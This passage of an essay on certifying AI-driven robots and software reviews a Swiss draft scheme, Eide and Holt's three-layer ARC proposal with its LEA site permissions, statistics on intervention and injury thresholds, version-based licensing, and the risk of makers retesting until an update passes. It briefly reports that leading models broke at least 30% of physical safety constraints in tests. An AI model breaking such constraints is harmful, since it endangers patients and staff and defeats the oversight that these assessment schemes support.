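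The method needs enough samples of everything that matters, which is hard to achieve. In *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues try out a draft Swiss scheme on software that finds vehicles in photographs of building sites. They kept 5% of their 12,963 images for the final test. Only 456 of the vehicles in the full set were mobile cranes, so the test set should have had about 23. Even if the software found all 23, it could still miss one crane in eight in general. An assessor who looked only at the average over all vehicles would not notice how weak the evidence about cranes was.

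Assessors can already use statistical testing for failures that happen fairly often, such as misread ward names, but for severe collisions they still need a guard and an argument about the design.

Eide and Holt propose a broader scheme called ARC. It has three layers:

1. The AI model takes ASIMOV, a set of tests from Google DeepMind about physical danger.
2. An independent body scores the complete robot on CRAB, which covers eight abilities, such as correcting its own mistakes and refusing requests outside its authority.
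3. The site's operator grants permission for one robot to do one type of task at one site, under a scheme called LEA.

Eide and Holt's central point is that a robot shouldn't be allowed to do something just because it can. It may be reasonable to give the same robot more freedom in a warehouse than in a care home. LEA also rules out using evidence from an institution to justify work in a private household, and automatically reduces the robot's permitted autonomy when its record gets worse. These are good ideas, and the automatic reduction would help with certificates that otherwise stay valid while the system changes.

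The measurements are much weaker. In Eide and Holt's invented example, a meal-delivery robot has a weighted average of 857 on CRAB but scores only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations. An assessor could set a minimum of 750 and give only conditional approval, so the robot's strengths would not hide this weakness. But nobody can yet say how many failures per thousand meals a score of 720 implies, because the scheme does not fully specify how to build or score the test scenarios.

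LEA's thresholds are concrete enough to check. To work with less supervision in a care home, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions are independent, robots of different quality would pass this often:

| Robot's true rate of interventions | Chance of passing after 400 hours |
|---|---|
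| Half the limit | 91% |
| Exactly the limit | 74% |
| Twice the limit | 41% |
| Four times the limit | 9% |

To be 95% confident that a robot meets the limit, the assessor would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. The hospital could instead pool the records of its twenty identical robots. If each worked 400 hours, 12 or fewer interventions in the combined 8,000 hours would be enough. LEA would still have to allow one robot's record to count toward another's permission.

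The 400 hours provide even less evidence about injuries. If the robot hurts nobody in that time, we can conclude only that it causes fewer than about one injury per 130 hours, and the hospital's limit is one per 100,000. At the model layer, the suggested limit for a first trial is that the AI break physical safety constraints in fewer than 15% of test scenarios, and a model close to that limit would need a very good guard.

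Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals without an empirical basis and invite comments on LEA until 30 November 2026. They also wrote a company paper, and their company, Wybe Labs, created both CRAB and LEA. They report that the best AI models broke at least 30% of the constraints, but those models were released in 2025, and the constraints were physical limits such as force and reach. The figure does not measure how often a robot would hand over the insulin.

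We could also license AI systems as we license professionals. Fisher and colleagues use human licences to work out what a system should be able to do, but the form of the licence is also useful. A learner driver has a restricted permit, a pilot qualifies for particular types of aircraft, and a surgeon can be suspended. LEA's provisional and earned grants follow the same pattern.

Licensing an AI system differs from licensing a person because copies of the system can share the same fault. A software fault that sends one hospital robot into a closed ward may send all twenty there, whereas a hospital does not suspend every surgeon from the same medical school when one operates on the wrong knee. A licence for an AI system should therefore apply to a version, so that every copy is suspended after a serious fault until engineers have shown which ones share it. A short examination also reveals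 less about software than about people, so the probation has to be longer. With these changes, a licence is a sensible way to control when and where a system works, but it still depends on another method to measure how well the system works.

### Is certification worth the trouble?

Certification is expensive. The draft Swiss scheme has 73 objectives for reliability and transparency alone, with 256 ways of showing that a system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if European and American regulators each demand their own process, the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would pay that cost, which gives them a reason to object, but duplicated tests would add little safety. EASA limits the burden by matching the effort to the risk. For example, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. Makers can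 also save money by narrowing the purpose, since a robot that carries only sealed boxes needs fewer tests than one that also answers questions.

A maker may also learn to pass the test instead of doing the job, even without cheating as Volkswagen did. Suppose an eye-screening update must detect the disease in at least 170 of 200 patients who have it, or 85%. An update with a true detection rate of 80% has about a 4% chance of passing. If the maker tests ten such versions, each on a new group of patients, and submits the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 35%. The assessor should therefore hold the test data, draw new samples for each attempt and count the attempts. This makes testing slower, but if the maker can repeat a test in private until it passes, a pass is very weak evidence that the update works.

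False assurance is a harder problem, because even an accurate certificate can mislead people who do not read it. A nurse who sees a TÜV sticker on a robot may stop watching where it goes. Assessors can list on the first page the configuration, the purpose, the limits and anything they did not examine, much as the FDA listed the patients for whom clinics should not use IDx-DR. Buyers could refuse to accept "certified" in a sales brochure unless it names the standard and the part of the product it covers. Some people will still trust the sticker, so the hospital should put its safeguards in the robot.

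Finally, software can change faster than anyone can certify it. The FAA plans to begin with "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and leave "learning" AI for later. EASA expects an analysis of the effects whenever the hardware or software that runs a model changes. Change control plans speed this up for updates the maker can foresee. None of these measures helps with a rented model that its supplier may change without notice. An assessor should certify a robot that uses such a model only if the robot would be safe whatever answer the model gave.
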